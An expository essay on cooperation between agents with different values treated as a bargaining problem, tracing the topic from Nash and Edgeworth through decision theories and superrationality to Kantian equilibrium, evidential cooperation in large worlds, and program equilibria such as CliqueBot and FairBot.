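# Cooperation between different agents as a bargaining problem: who gets the larger share of the gains

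## Gains from cooperation and the question of how to divide them

In economics and game theory, a bargaining problem is a situation in which two or more parties can all gain by cooperating, and can do so in several ways that divide the gains differently. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) gives as examples an employer negotiating with a labour union, two states trading with each other, and a single seller facing a single buyer. Many different wages would leave both the employer and the union better off than if the factory closed, so both want a deal, but the union prefers a higher wage and the employer a lower one.

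The simplest bargaining problem is "dividing the dollar", which *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) treats as the archetype. Two players can share a dollar in any way they both accept, and they get nothing if they never agree. If they have the same needs, fifty cents each seems the obvious answer. In most cooperation, however, one party contributes more, needs the deal less, or wants something that the other can easily supply. Then even people who sincerely want to be fair can disagree about what fairness requires.

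In a bargaining problem, the parties cannot separate their shared interests from their opposed ones, because the gains they disagree over exist only if they cooperate. This idea takes some getting used to. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) recalled a visit from a former British defence minister who was writing a book on disarmament. The minister had always known that conflict could exist alongside common interest, but had thought the two were separable.

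### Measuring what each party wants

Stating the problem exactly requires numbers for how much each party wants each outcome. Game theorists use utility, a number that represents an agent's preferences, and they measure it by the gambles the agent would accept. They don't use amounts of money because a hundred pounds may matter a great deal to one person and hardly at all to another.

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the 1944 book that founded game theory, von Neumann and Morgenstern used drinks to illustrate how to compare the strength of a person's preferences. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. To find out whether the step from milk to coffee is bigger than the step from coffee to tea, we can offer them a choice between coffee and a coin toss that gives them either tea or milk. If they choose the coffee, the step from milk to coffee is bigger.

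Varying the odds shows where coffee falls between milk and tea. If milk has a utility of 0 and tea has a utility of 1, a person who is indifferent between coffee for certain and a 70% chance of tea with a 30% chance of milk gives coffee a utility of 0.7. Such a scale exists for any agent whose preferences meet a few conditions, chiefly that the agent can rank any two prospects, that the rankings are never circular, and that a small enough change in the odds never reverses a strict preference. The agent then always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

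Assigning 0 to milk and 1 to tea was arbitrary. If milk is 10 and tea is 30 instead, coffee goes from 0.7 to 24 and the coin toss from 0.5 to 20. The person still makes the same choices, including coffee over the coin toss. In general, if *u* is a utility function for some agent, so is *au + b*, for any number *b* and any positive number *a*. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they measure the same temperatures with a different zero and a different size of degree.

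The comparison between utility and temperature breaks down when there are two agents. One thermometer can measure two rooms, but each agent's utility scale comes from that agent's own choices. A's choices show how strongly A wants one thing relative to another, but not whether A wants something more than B does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded in a footnote that their construction gives no basis for comparing different people's utilities. "Equal utility" therefore has no fixed meaning between two agents, which matters a good deal when they try to split something evenly.

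### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to the bargaining problem

The best-known model of cooperation is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, uses these payoffs, with player 1's utility first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
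| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. It is the only one in this game, and it leaves each player with 1 when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

Baumann points out that it often isn't clear what cooperation consists in, because the parties could share the surplus in many ways. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it seems clear, and the difficulty is reaching cooperation at all. But the question of how to divide the gains arises there too if the players can sign a contract. They could agree to toss a coin between mutual cooperation and the outcome in which player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates, which gives expected payoffs of 3.5 for player 1 and 1.5 for player 2. Both do better than under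 mutual defection, and player 1 prefers this contract to mutual cooperation. Hardly anyone proposes it, presumably because the game is symmetric and (3, 3) gives both players the same payoff.

A few terms allow the problem to be stated without the symmetry. The feasible set contains every combination of payoffs the parties can reach together, including by lottery, so the straight line joining any two points of the set lies inside it. The disagreement point gives the payoff each party receives if they reach no agreement. Nash set both payoffs to zero, which is always possible by shifting the two payoff scales, and noted that each scale could still be stretched or shrunk. The gains from trade are what the parties can obtain together beyond their disagreement payoffs. The Pareto frontier consists of the feasible outcomes at which no party can gain unless another loses. A division rule, which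 economists call a bargaining solution, is a function that takes a feasible set and a disagreement point and returns one outcome.

In one example, two agents, A and B, have a disagreement point of (0, 0), with A's payoff listed first. Their Pareto frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 6) to (6, 4) to (12, 0). They can also reach any point between the frontier and the disagreement point, for instance by carrying out an agreement badly.

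Both agents prefer (6, 4) to the (0, 0) they get without a deal, but they disagree over the terms of cooperation. A would rather move along the frontier towards (12, 0), and B towards (0, 6). A might propose a coin toss between (6, 4) and (12, 0), which is worth (9, 2), while B might propose one between (0, 6) and (6, 4), which is worth (3, 5). Both agents would do better under either proposal than with no deal, but if each holds out for its own proposal, they end up at (0, 0).

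An instruction to split the gains evenly by giving both agents the same utility is incomplete until somebody fixes a rate of exchange between their utility scales, and the agents' preferences over lotteries do not determine one. The frontier point with equal payoffs is (4.5, 4.5). Doubling B's scale changes none of B's choices, but the frontier then joins (0, 12), (6, 8) and (12, 0), and the payoffs are equal at about 6.86. In B's old units that point is (6.86, 3.43), so A has gained more than two units and B has lost about one, although only the notation changed. Some division rules in the literature avoid the need for an exchange rate between the scales, and others accept it.

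Nash equilibrium does not pick a point either. Binmore and colleagues show why with the dollar example, and the same argument applies here. If A commits to accepting nothing below 9, B can do no better than settle for 2. If B insists on at least 2, A can do no better than 9. The demands of 9 and 2 therefore form an equilibrium, as do 3 and 5, or the two payoffs at any other point on the frontier. Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has a single, bad equilibrium, this game has many, and most of them are good for both parties.

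### Why economists called the terms indeterminate

The economist F. Y. Edgeworth reached much the same conclusion in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), stating generally that "contract without competition is indeterminate". His example was Robinson Crusoe hiring Friday under a contract that sets an amount of labour and a wage. Both men could usually gain by changing a contract picked at random, but no change suits them both if the contract is already on what Edgeworth called the contract curve. In terms of payoffs, this curve corresponds to the Pareto frontier. At one end of its usable part, Friday does no better than he would working by himself, and at the other end the same is true of Crusoe. Both want some contract on the curve, but their interests are directly opposed all along it.

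Competition helps settle the division. Suppose two identical Crusoes and two identical Fridays have paired off and settled near the end of the curve that favours the Fridays. One Friday can strike a deal with both Crusoes that all three prefer. The other Friday, left with no employer, has to offer better terms, and the settlement moves away from the extreme. The same happens at the end that favours the Crusoes. As more people join each side, the range of stable contracts shrinks, and in a perfect market the result is determinate. Two isolated parties have no rivals, so competition cannot settle their division, and Edgeworth thought that political agreements were always in this position.

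When the terms are open, each side has a reason to conceal how much it would really give, and Edgeworth complained of the resulting "objectionable arts of higgling". He proposed arbitration to achieve the greatest total utility for everyone concerned. This requires adding Crusoe's utility to Friday's, which Edgeworth believed he could do because he took the smallest noticeable increment of pleasure as a unit that counts the same for everybody. Utility measured by lotteries has no such unit, so the total depends on the scale chosen for each person, just as the even split did.

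Alfred Marshall, the leading English economist of the time, thought the indeterminacy would mostly disappear in practice. *Determinacy Restored*, the HET Website's history of the dispute, reconstructs his argument. If an extra pound is worth about the same to the traders however many pounds they hold, they will end up trading the same quantity of goods for money, whatever sequence of trades they make. Edgeworth replied in 1891 that this fixes how much of the good changes hands but not how much money is paid for it. His reply seems decisive here, since the payment determines how the gains are divided.

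By 1944 the indeterminacy of two-party exchange was familiar enough for von Neumann and Morgenstern to cite it as an example of a result economists might already know. Their own theory did not resolve it. Nash observed that they calculated a game's value to each player only for two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. In other games, according to Binmore and colleagues, they suggested that the outcome would depend on psychological properties of the players, which their theory left out. Other economists had for years made a similar suggestion, using the term "bargaining ability".

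Skilled negotiators probably get more, but this explains little unless someone can measure skill separately from who won. It also doesn't explain how two equally skilled parties would choose from the whole frontier of possible agreements. Nash studied that case, assuming two highly rational bargainers of equal skill who each fully knew the other's preferences. He held that the opportunity to bargain should have a definite value for each of them, and derived the first of several rules for dividing the gains.

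### How decision theories treat another agent's choice

So far we have described the agents' preferences and the possible outcomes, but not how each agent reasons. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and preferences. Its main schools disagree about what an agent may assume about other agents who are predicting it or reasoning as it does. The usual test is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already filled the boxes and left. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise it is empty.

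Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected effects. Taking both boxes cannot change what is in them and always brings an extra $1,000, so an agent following this theory takes both. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with simultaneous choices, the agent defects for the same reason.

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that the agent would be happiest to learn it had performed. Taking one box is worth $990,000 on average, while taking both is worth $11,000, so the theory recommends taking one. The standard objection is that an act can be good news without helping to bring about the good outcome. If a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself does no harm, the simple form of the theory still recommends against smoking, even though abstaining does not prevent cancer.

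Three newer theories are meant to recommend both taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) develops one of them, in which the agent treats its decision as the output of a computation that may also be running elsewhere, such as in the predictor's model of the agent. The agent chooses as though it were setting the output of every instance of that computation at once. The lesion does not run this computation, so the agent smokes.

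Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. The agent chooses a policy that assigns an action to every observation it might make, and judges that policy from the standpoint of someone who has not yet observed anything. It then follows the policy even when a later observation makes another action look better.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gave a more general formulation, in which the agent asks which output of its own decision function would yield the best outcome. The paper compares the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither causes the other to show 7336, but anyone who sees one display can be fairly sure what the other shows. Two agents' choices have a logical correlation when they are linked in this way because the agents run the same or similar reasoning. This correlation gives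 an agent following functional decision theory a reason to cooperate with an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The theory requires an agent to know what depends logically on what, but nobody yet has a theory of how to find this out, and this gap matters for agents who are not copies. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) restates the theory formally and finds that choosing a policy is not enough to secure cooperation even with a twin. The agent must also treat the twin's policy as a logical consequence of its own. The description of the twin case specifies this dependence, but it is much less clear for A and B, who have different payoffs. If A concludes that it should hold out for (9, 2), similar reasoning might lead B to accept 2 or to hold out for (3, 5).

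## Why copies agree and different agents need not

Two exact copies playing the Prisoner's Dilemma can each work out, without communicating, that they should cooperate. The following argument uses the payoffs in Baumann's table.

1. Both players reason in the same way, and the game looks the same from either side.
2. The same reasoning about the same problem gives the same answer, so the players will choose alike.
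3. Only two outcomes are therefore possible: both cooperate (C, C) or both defect (D, D).
4. Each player gets 3 from (C, C) and 1 from (D, D), so both prefer (C, C).
5. Each player cooperates.

Randomising doesn't improve on this. If both copies cooperate with probability *p*, each expects 1 + 2*p*, which is highest when *p* is 1.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) called this kind of reasoning superrationality in a column first published in *Scientific American* in 1983. He compared the players to two schoolchildren in distant counties who both divide 507 by 13, much as Yudkowsky and Soares later used two calculators. A child who corrects a mistaken 49 to 39 doesn't change the other child's answer, but learns what it is. Hofstadter defined superrational thinkers as rational thinkers who rely on one another to be rational and take into account that they belong to a group of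 superrational thinkers.

Hofstadter tried the dilemma on twenty people. Each would get $57 if all of them cooperated and $19 if all defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator $15. One participant, Scott Buresh, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, guessed that about a third of the others would too, and calculated that defecting would then pay him about three times as much. Hofstadter objected that this kind of calculation favours defection however many people cooperate, because it treats their choices as independent of one's own. Buresh had used his own inclinations to predict what the others would do, but he didn't treat his final decision as evidence of theirs.

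Causal decision theorists would agree with Buresh and defect even against an exact copy. Even if they are wrong and the argument works for copies, it still has problems when the players have different payoffs, options or values.

### What counts as the same choice

Hofstadter's method requires a symmetric game. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) defines a game as symmetric when the players have identical sets of strategies and swapping the players leaves the payoffs unchanged. Superrational players in such a game both do the same thing, so the possible outcomes lie on the diagonal of the payoff table, and both players rank those outcomes in the same order.

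If the options differ, there may be no diagonal. Friday can offer labour and Crusoe can offer wages, and no amount of labour is "the same" as a given wage until somebody supplies a conversion. Differences in values cause a similar problem even when the options have the same names. Suppose A would rather spend the evening at a concert and B at a film, but both would rather go together than alone:

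| | B goes to the concert | B goes to the film |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to the concert** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A goes to the film** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If choosing alike means going to the same place, the possible outcomes are (3, 2) and (2, 3). A prefers the first and B prefers the second, so the fourth step of the argument fails. But choosing alike could also mean that each goes to its own favourite event, or that each goes to the other's favourite. Described this way, the game is symmetric and Hofstadter's method applies. A then goes to the concert alone and B goes to the film alone, and each gets a payoff of 1.

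Randomising helps a little. If A and B each go to their own favourite with probability *p*, each expects 5*p* − 4*p*², which peaks at about 1.56 when *p* is 5/8. That is still less than the 2 that either would get by yielding while the other insists. Identical reasoning tends to produce identical actions, but A and B need one of them to insist and the other to yield.

Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, extended superrationality to games without symmetry. He assumed that the players predict each other correctly whatever they do, so if A had chosen differently, B would have foreseen it and might have chosen differently too. To solve a game under this assumption, we find the highest payoff each player can guarantee itself, delete every outcome that gives some player less, and repeat with the outcomes that remain. If a single outcome survives, no other outcome is better for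 both players.

In one three-by-three game in the paper, this procedure leaves the outcome (6, 8), which both players prefer to the Nash equilibrium at (5, 6). In the concert and film game, however, it eliminates every outcome. A can guarantee 1 by going to the concert and B can guarantee 1 by going to the film, so it eliminates (0, 0). Among the remaining outcomes, A can guarantee 2 by going to the film and B can guarantee 2 by going to the concert, so it eliminates (1, 1) too. Now each can apparently guarantee 3 by going to its own favourite, but no outcome gives both players 3. Fourny acknowledged that some games have no solution of this kind. He also excluded lotteries, which A and B need to reach most points on their frontier.

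The same difficulty had come up in timeless decision theory. In 2009 Yudkowsky listed problems that the theory could not yet solve, including how to decide when several agents have asymmetric choices and each wants its decision to depend on the others'. The theory worked only when an agent could treat the other's decision as a function of its own. Sometimes the problem itself specifies that function. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, for instance, a driver who can read faces rescues a stranded traveller only if the traveller will pay $100 on reaching town. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between similar agents, the function comes from the symmetry between them.

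Without either, the agents face a regress. If B will cooperate regardless, A does better by defecting, so A wants to cooperate only if B's cooperation depends on A's. B likewise wants to cooperate only if A's cooperation depends on B's. But whether it does depends in turn on whether B's cooperation depends on A's. Yudkowsky wrote that, outside the special case of predictable symmetry, "I do not know how to resolve the resulting infinite regress".

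A reader replied in the comments that the regress wasn't the main obstacle, since programs that refer to their own and each other's code can get around it. The reader argued that the asymmetric case is hard because fair division is hard, and that the same method would work in asymmetric games if everyone already accepted some procedure for dividing the gains. The concert example supports this diagnosis, since A and B would disagree about where to go even if each could see exactly how the other was going to respond.

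### Kantian equilibrium and its three barriers

Perhaps unequal agents could still act alike in a more general sense. The economist John Roemer proposed one such sense in 2010, based on Kant's idea that we should act only in ways we could want everyone to act. In a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, no agent would want everyone to scale their actions up or down by the same factor. The actions can differ in size, so a rich agent and a poor agent can both take part.

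Sloev and Lianos (2026) tested this idea in *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* on two agents who pay for a public good. Each agent divides an endowment between a contribution and private consumption. An agent's utility is ln *B* + ln *c*, where *B* is the total contributed by both and *c* is the agent's own consumption. This equals ln(*Bc*), so each agent wants to make the product *Bc* as large as possible.

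Let the poor agent have 4 and the rich agent 8. In the Nash equilibrium, the poor agent contributes nothing and the rich agent contributes 4, so the public good and both agents' consumption all equal 4. Sloev and Lianos compare this with two Kantian equilibria, which give the following results for these endowments:

| | Contributions (poor, rich) | Consumption (poor, rich) | Public good | Poor agent's utility | Rich agent's utility |
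|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0, 4 | 4, 4 | 4 | 2 ln 4 ≈ 2.77 | 2 ln 4 ≈ 2.77 |
| Scaling contributions | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | 6 | ln 12 ≈ 2.48 | ln 24 ≈ 3.18 |
| Scaling consumption, equal shares | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 6 | ln 18 ≈ 2.89 | ln 18 ≈ 2.89 |

When the agents scale contributions, each gives half of its endowment. Multiplying both contributions by a factor *a* makes the poor agent's product 6*a*(4 − 2*a*) and the rich agent's 6*a*(8 − 4*a*). Both products are largest when *a* is 1, so this is an equilibrium: neither agent would want everyone to give more or less. No other outcome is better for both agents. But the poor agent was better off in the Nash equilibrium, so it will refuse to take part.

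This is the first barrier that Sloev and Lianos describe. In their model, the poor agent gains from scaling contributions only if the rich agent's endowment is less than 5/4 of its own, which here would mean less than 5. The exact threshold depends on their utility function, but strikingly little inequality is enough to remove the poor agent's gain.

The next barrier is choosing what to scale. If the agents scale consumption instead of contributions, they can both consume 3, and both do better than in the Nash equilibrium. The poor agent prefers this arrangement, and the rich agent prefers scaling contributions. Both arrangements are symmetric in a reasonable sense, since the agents give up the same share of what they have when they scale contributions and keep the same amount when they scale consumption. Kant's principle requires them to act alike but doesn't specify which arrangement counts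 as acting alike.

Even if the two agents agreed to scale consumption, they would still face a bargaining problem, with the Nash equilibrium as its disagreement point. When consumption is scaled, any division in which they consume 6 units in total is a Kantian equilibrium, provided that the poor agent consumes no more than its endowment. Both agents do better than in the Nash equilibrium if the poor agent consumes between 2.67 and 3.33 of those units, but within that range their interests are exactly opposed.

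Sloev and Lianos suggest that the rich agent could get the poor one to cooperate by transferring some of its endowment beforehand. With endowments of 4 and 8, a transfer of between 1.33 and 2.67 would make scaling contributions better for both than the original Nash equilibrium. A transfer of 2 would make them equally rich and lead to the equal-consumption outcome. So transfers remove the first barrier, but the agents must then bargain over the size of the transfer.

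The agents may also look ahead. Sloev and Lianos sketch a sequence in which agents first decide whether to cooperate, then choose a scale, and then, if necessary, choose a division. Agents who expect the last stage to break down might scale contributions just to avoid it, even if another arrangement would be fairer. A poor agent who expects this might not join at all. The sequence is an interpretation of the results and not a formal model, but it shows how an unsettled division can prevent cooperation that both sides want. Sloev and Lianos assume that the agents can bind themselves to their agreements, so these problems do not depend on the temptation to cheat.

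### Cooperation between agents who never meet

In all these examples the agents at least know whom they are dealing with. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applied superrationality to agents who have different values and can never communicate. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains distant civilisations whose members think about decisions much as we do. We and they can't affect each other, but some of them may care about what happens here, and some of us about what happens there.

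Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and your part of the universe contains very little of it. You can reduce it slightly further, for a gain of 1 by your values, or create something that agents elsewhere would value at 100, such as a happy society that produces interesting art. Someone far away cares mainly about art, already has plenty of it, and could easily relieve a lot of suffering. If you both reason alike, your decision to promote their values is evidence that they will promote yours. Oesterheld later called this idea evidential cooperation in large worlds.

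Different agents who cooperate without communicating can't negotiate how to divide the gains. Oesterheld's example of superrational cake cutting illustrates this. Three players with strongly correlated reasoning can send each other cake but can't talk. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry and has one cake of each. Player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla and has three vanilla cakes. Player 3 likes both equally and has one strawberry cake.

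If a cake of a player's less favoured flavour is worth 1, the players start with utilities of 3, 3 and 1. If player 1 ends up with one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 with one strawberry, and player 3 with two vanilla, the utilities rise to 5, 4 and 2. But infinitely many other divisions would also leave everyone better off. Knowing that the others think in similar ways doesn't tell player 1 how much vanilla to expect in return for sending player 2 some strawberry cake, because the players are not deciding about the same cakes.

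Oesterheld points out that symmetry comes in degrees. If one player gains slightly more than the others from mutual cooperation, what to do may still be obvious. The correlation between the players' decisions presumably weakens as their positions diverge, but nobody has a good way to measure it.

Sometimes agents can recover the symmetry by deciding before they know their positions. In another of Oesterheld's examples, one agent likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite tastes. Tomorrow each can press one of two buttons on a cake machine. The first button sends cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 20% more cake to the other agent. The machine makes only one flavour, and the agents don't yet know which.

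Suppose the smaller portion is one cake and both flavours are equally likely. Each agent expects a utility of 1.5 if both keep their own cake, 1.8 if each sends cake to the other, and 2.2 if they send everything to whoever likes the flavour more, so today they both prefer the third plan.

Tomorrow they learn that the machine makes vanilla. The agent who prefers strawberry now gets nothing under the plan, but would have got 1 by keeping the cake. An updateless agent still follows the plan. Before the agents knew the flavour, they were in the same position, so it was obvious how to divide the gains.

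This won't work for A and B as they stand. Each cake eater could average its own utility over the two flavours, but an agent imagining that it might turn out to be either A or B would have to compare A's utility with B's. Their preferences don't determine how many units of A's utility equal one unit of B's.

### Choosing weights is choosing shares

Since the players can't work out what each action correlates with, Oesterheld looked for a single compromise utility function that they could all maximise. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if such a compromise ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever every player does, it must be equivalent to a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

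Oesterheld argued, with moderate confidence but no formal proof, that everyone should use the same weights, because agents who favour their own values will miss some mutually beneficial trades. Treutlein (2023) proved this in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* for agents whose actions contribute separately to each utility. The result is on the Pareto frontier if all of them maximise the same weighted sum, with positive weights, but not if two of them use different relative weights and the limits of what each can produce form smooth curves.

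Building the frontier of A and B from two resources shows why. Suppose A's resource can produce 6 units of utility for A or 4 for B, and B's resource can produce 6 for A or 2 for B. Each agent can also split its resource between the two uses. The two resources then give the frontier from (0, 6) through (6, 4) to (12, 0). If both resources lie idle without an agreement, the disagreement point is (0, 0), as before.

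Now suppose that both agents count one unit of B's utility as worth two of A's. A then produces 4 for B, which counts as 8, rather than 6 for A. B produces 6 for A rather than 2 for B, which would count as 4. They reach (6, 4). But if A counts B's units at 1 each and B counts them at 4 each, both agents spend their resources on themselves. They then reach (6, 2), which is 2 units worse for B and no better for A.

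The frontier in this example has a corner, so the weights needn't match exactly. A could use a weight of 2 and B a weight of 2.5, and they would still reach (6, 4). Treutlein expects small differences to be harmless at such corners, but on a smooth frontier any difference wastes some of the gains.

The agents therefore need a common set of weights, and the weights determine who gets what. If we fix A's weight at 1 and call B's weight *w*, the three corners have weighted sums of 12, 6 + 4*w* and 6*w*. The agents will choose as follows:

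| Weight on B's utility | Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | (12, 0) | 12 | 0 |
| Between 1.5 and 3 | (6, 4) | 6 | 4 |
| Above 3 | (0, 6) | 0 | 6 |

When the weight is exactly 1.5, every point between (6, 4) and (12, 0) has the same weighted sum, including A's earlier proposal of (9, 2). B's proposal of (3, 5) ties with other points when the weight is 3. The agents would need an instruction beyond the weights to reach either proposal.

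Even when both agents get a weight of 1, their shares depend on the scales used to measure their preferences. On the present scales, equal weights lead to (12, 0), where B gains nothing from cooperating. If we double the numbers on B's scale, equal weights lead to (6, 4), and if we quadruple them, to (0, 6), though B's preferences haven't changed. Agents who argue about weights are therefore, in effect, arguing about shares.

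Oesterheld considered several ways to make the scales comparable. One is to set each agent's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1, but this can require a millionaire to devote half of her resources to a beggar's wishes and get little in return. He preferred weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise. He acknowledged that this still requires comparing gains between people, although a mistake does less harm if everyone at least gains something.

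Such weights may not exist. In the cake example, maximising a weighted sum normally gives each flavour entirely to the player with the highest weighted value for it, so with two flavours and three players, at least one player gets no cake.

Another proposal is to rescale the utilities so that they have equal variance across the possible outcomes. Treutlein gives a case where this fails. Each of two players has two options, and the four resulting outcomes are worth (0, 0), (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2). Without cooperation, they get (0, 0). Both players' utilities already have the same variance, so the method adds them with equal weights and recommends (−1, 3). Player 1 would then get −1 instead of 0, so it would do better not to cooperate. Treutlein concludes that we should first choose a point on the frontier that benefits everyone and then derive the weights from it. I find this persuasive,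 but it means we can't use the weights to explain why the agents should choose that point.

### Bargaining with unknown partners

Treutlein went on to model the choice as a bargaining problem with incomplete information. There are *n* players in separate parts of the universe. Each has a type, which specifies its values and what it can do for the values of others. All of them start from the same probability distribution over types, and each then learns only its own. If *u*(*s*, *t*) is the utility that a player of type *s* produces for a player of type *t*, a player of type *t* expects

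*u*(*t*, *t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*s* | *t*) *u*(*s*, *t*),

where *p*(*s* | *t*) is the probability that a player of type *t* gives to any other player's being of type *s*, and the sum runs over all types. The first term is what the player does for itself. With very many players it hardly matters, and nearly everything depends on what the others do and how common the player expects each type to be.

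The possible gains from compromise can shrink quickly when players think that most others share their values. Treutlein considers a case with two equally common types of player, where utility is the square root of the resources spent. If a player thinks that half of the others are of its own type, compromise produces about 41% more utility for it than everyone pursuing their own values. If it thinks that three quarters are, the gain is only about 5%. The gain falls much more slowly when utility is logarithmic. With a billion units of resources, it is about 93% in the first case and 30% in the second.

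Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium to find out which compromises superrational players could settle on. A dependency equilibrium is a set of beliefs about how the players' actions are correlated, under which each player's action is the best one given what it indicates about the others' actions. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one, although it is not a Nash equilibrium.

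Many other outcomes are also dependency equilibria. Treutlein proves that any outcome at least as good for every type as a Nash equilibrium is one. If (0, 0) is a Nash equilibrium for A and B, the beliefs that support (9, 2) are as consistent as the ones that support (3, 5). A may believe that B will accept 2 if A holds out for 9, while B believes that A will accept 3 if B holds out for 5. Either set of beliefs would work if both agents held it, but the definition doesn't determine which one they should hold.

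Treutlein also doubts that an agent can settle its beliefs before it chooses. To predict what a similar agent in a different position would do, A must consider how that agent is predicting A, and A's own policy for responding may change the answer. Yudkowsky described much the same circularity in 2009.

His tentative solution is a Schelling point, an option that people choose without communicating because they expect others to choose it too. He suggests Nash's division rule, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, partly because it follows from a few plausible axioms that others looking for such axioms may also find. In the version for incomplete information, each type's gain is weighted by how common that type is. He calls the argument informal and presents it as a judgement about psychology. I think that is right, because people on Earth have found several rules with plausible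 axioms and still disagree about them.

The rule also needs a disagreement point, and it is unclear what that means when no negotiations can break down. If A and B would each use their resource for themselves without a compromise, that point is (6, 2), not (0, 0). A would then have no reason to accept less than 6, which excludes B's proposal of (3, 5).

Different agents also don't all have to join the same compromise. In one of Treutlein's examples, Nash's rule gives three players 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, but the first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. He leaves open how to choose a compromise that no subgroup would abandon, and what happens if the players start from different probabilities.

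Treutlein also leaves open whether using a particular rule is evidence that others will use it. Two agents might reason similarly enough that both look for a fair compromise, but still find different ones. He expects this would waste some of the gains, but doesn't know how much, or whose values would lose the most.

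## Why being able to enforce an agreement does not choose one

Treutlein's agents have to guess how distant strangers reason. But even if A and B can read each other's decision procedures in full before they act, they still have to ensure that neither gains by breaking an agreement, and they have to choose which agreement to make. The need to choose is easy to miss in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual cooperation is the obvious agreement.

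People enforce agreements with courts, deposits and reputations, and sometimes with promises that depend on what someone else promises. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) give the example of a shop that advertises a price of $500 and promises to match any competitor. But if two shops both advertise $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this contradiction by letting each promise depend on the text of the other advertisement rather than on the resulting price. Computer programs can also make commitments that depend on each other's text.

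### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) defined a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium between the submitted programs. In one such equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players submit the same very short program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

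With the payoffs in Baumann's table, two players who both submit this program get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Each program only compares two texts and doesn't have to predict the other, so Yudkowsky's regress doesn't arise.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with its own clique. One extra space in the text is enough to turn cooperation into defection. J. V. Howard and R. P. McAfee each invented a CliqueBot in the 1980s, but *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues) notes that Howard wrote his in BASIC while McAfee used the language of recursion theory. Although the two programs embody the same idea, they would defect against each other.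 Players who rely on CliqueBot therefore have to agree on an exact text beforehand, which already takes some coordination.

Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that could cooperate without being copies of each other. Their simplest one, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about what programs do. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

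Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote about these problems on the forum LessWrong as cousin_it, proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other. The result is not obvious, because mutual defection also looks consistent.

His proof depends on Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. For any statement P, if the axioms prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", then they also prove P. The axioms therefore prove that conditional only for statements that they prove anyway.

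*AI cooperation in practice*, a LessWrong post from July 2010, includes a puzzle that applies Löb's theorem to a single program. The program checks every proof up to some enormous length, and returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and 0 otherwise. The code alone shows that if there is a short enough proof that the program returns 1, then it does return 1. This is the conditional in Löb's theorem, so such a proof exists, and with a high enough length limit the program finds it and returns 1.

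For two FairBots with different code, the argument goes as follows.

1. If there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second will find it and cooperate. The same holds the other way round.
2. So if there are proofs that each of them cooperates, both do cooperate.
3. A proof that both cooperate contains a proof about each. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do.
4. The axioms are strong enough to prove step 3. By Löb's theorem, they also prove that both cooperate.
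5. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

Two FairBots don't defect against each other because they treat the two actions differently. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and defects only if the search fails. Löb's theorem guarantees that the search succeeds.

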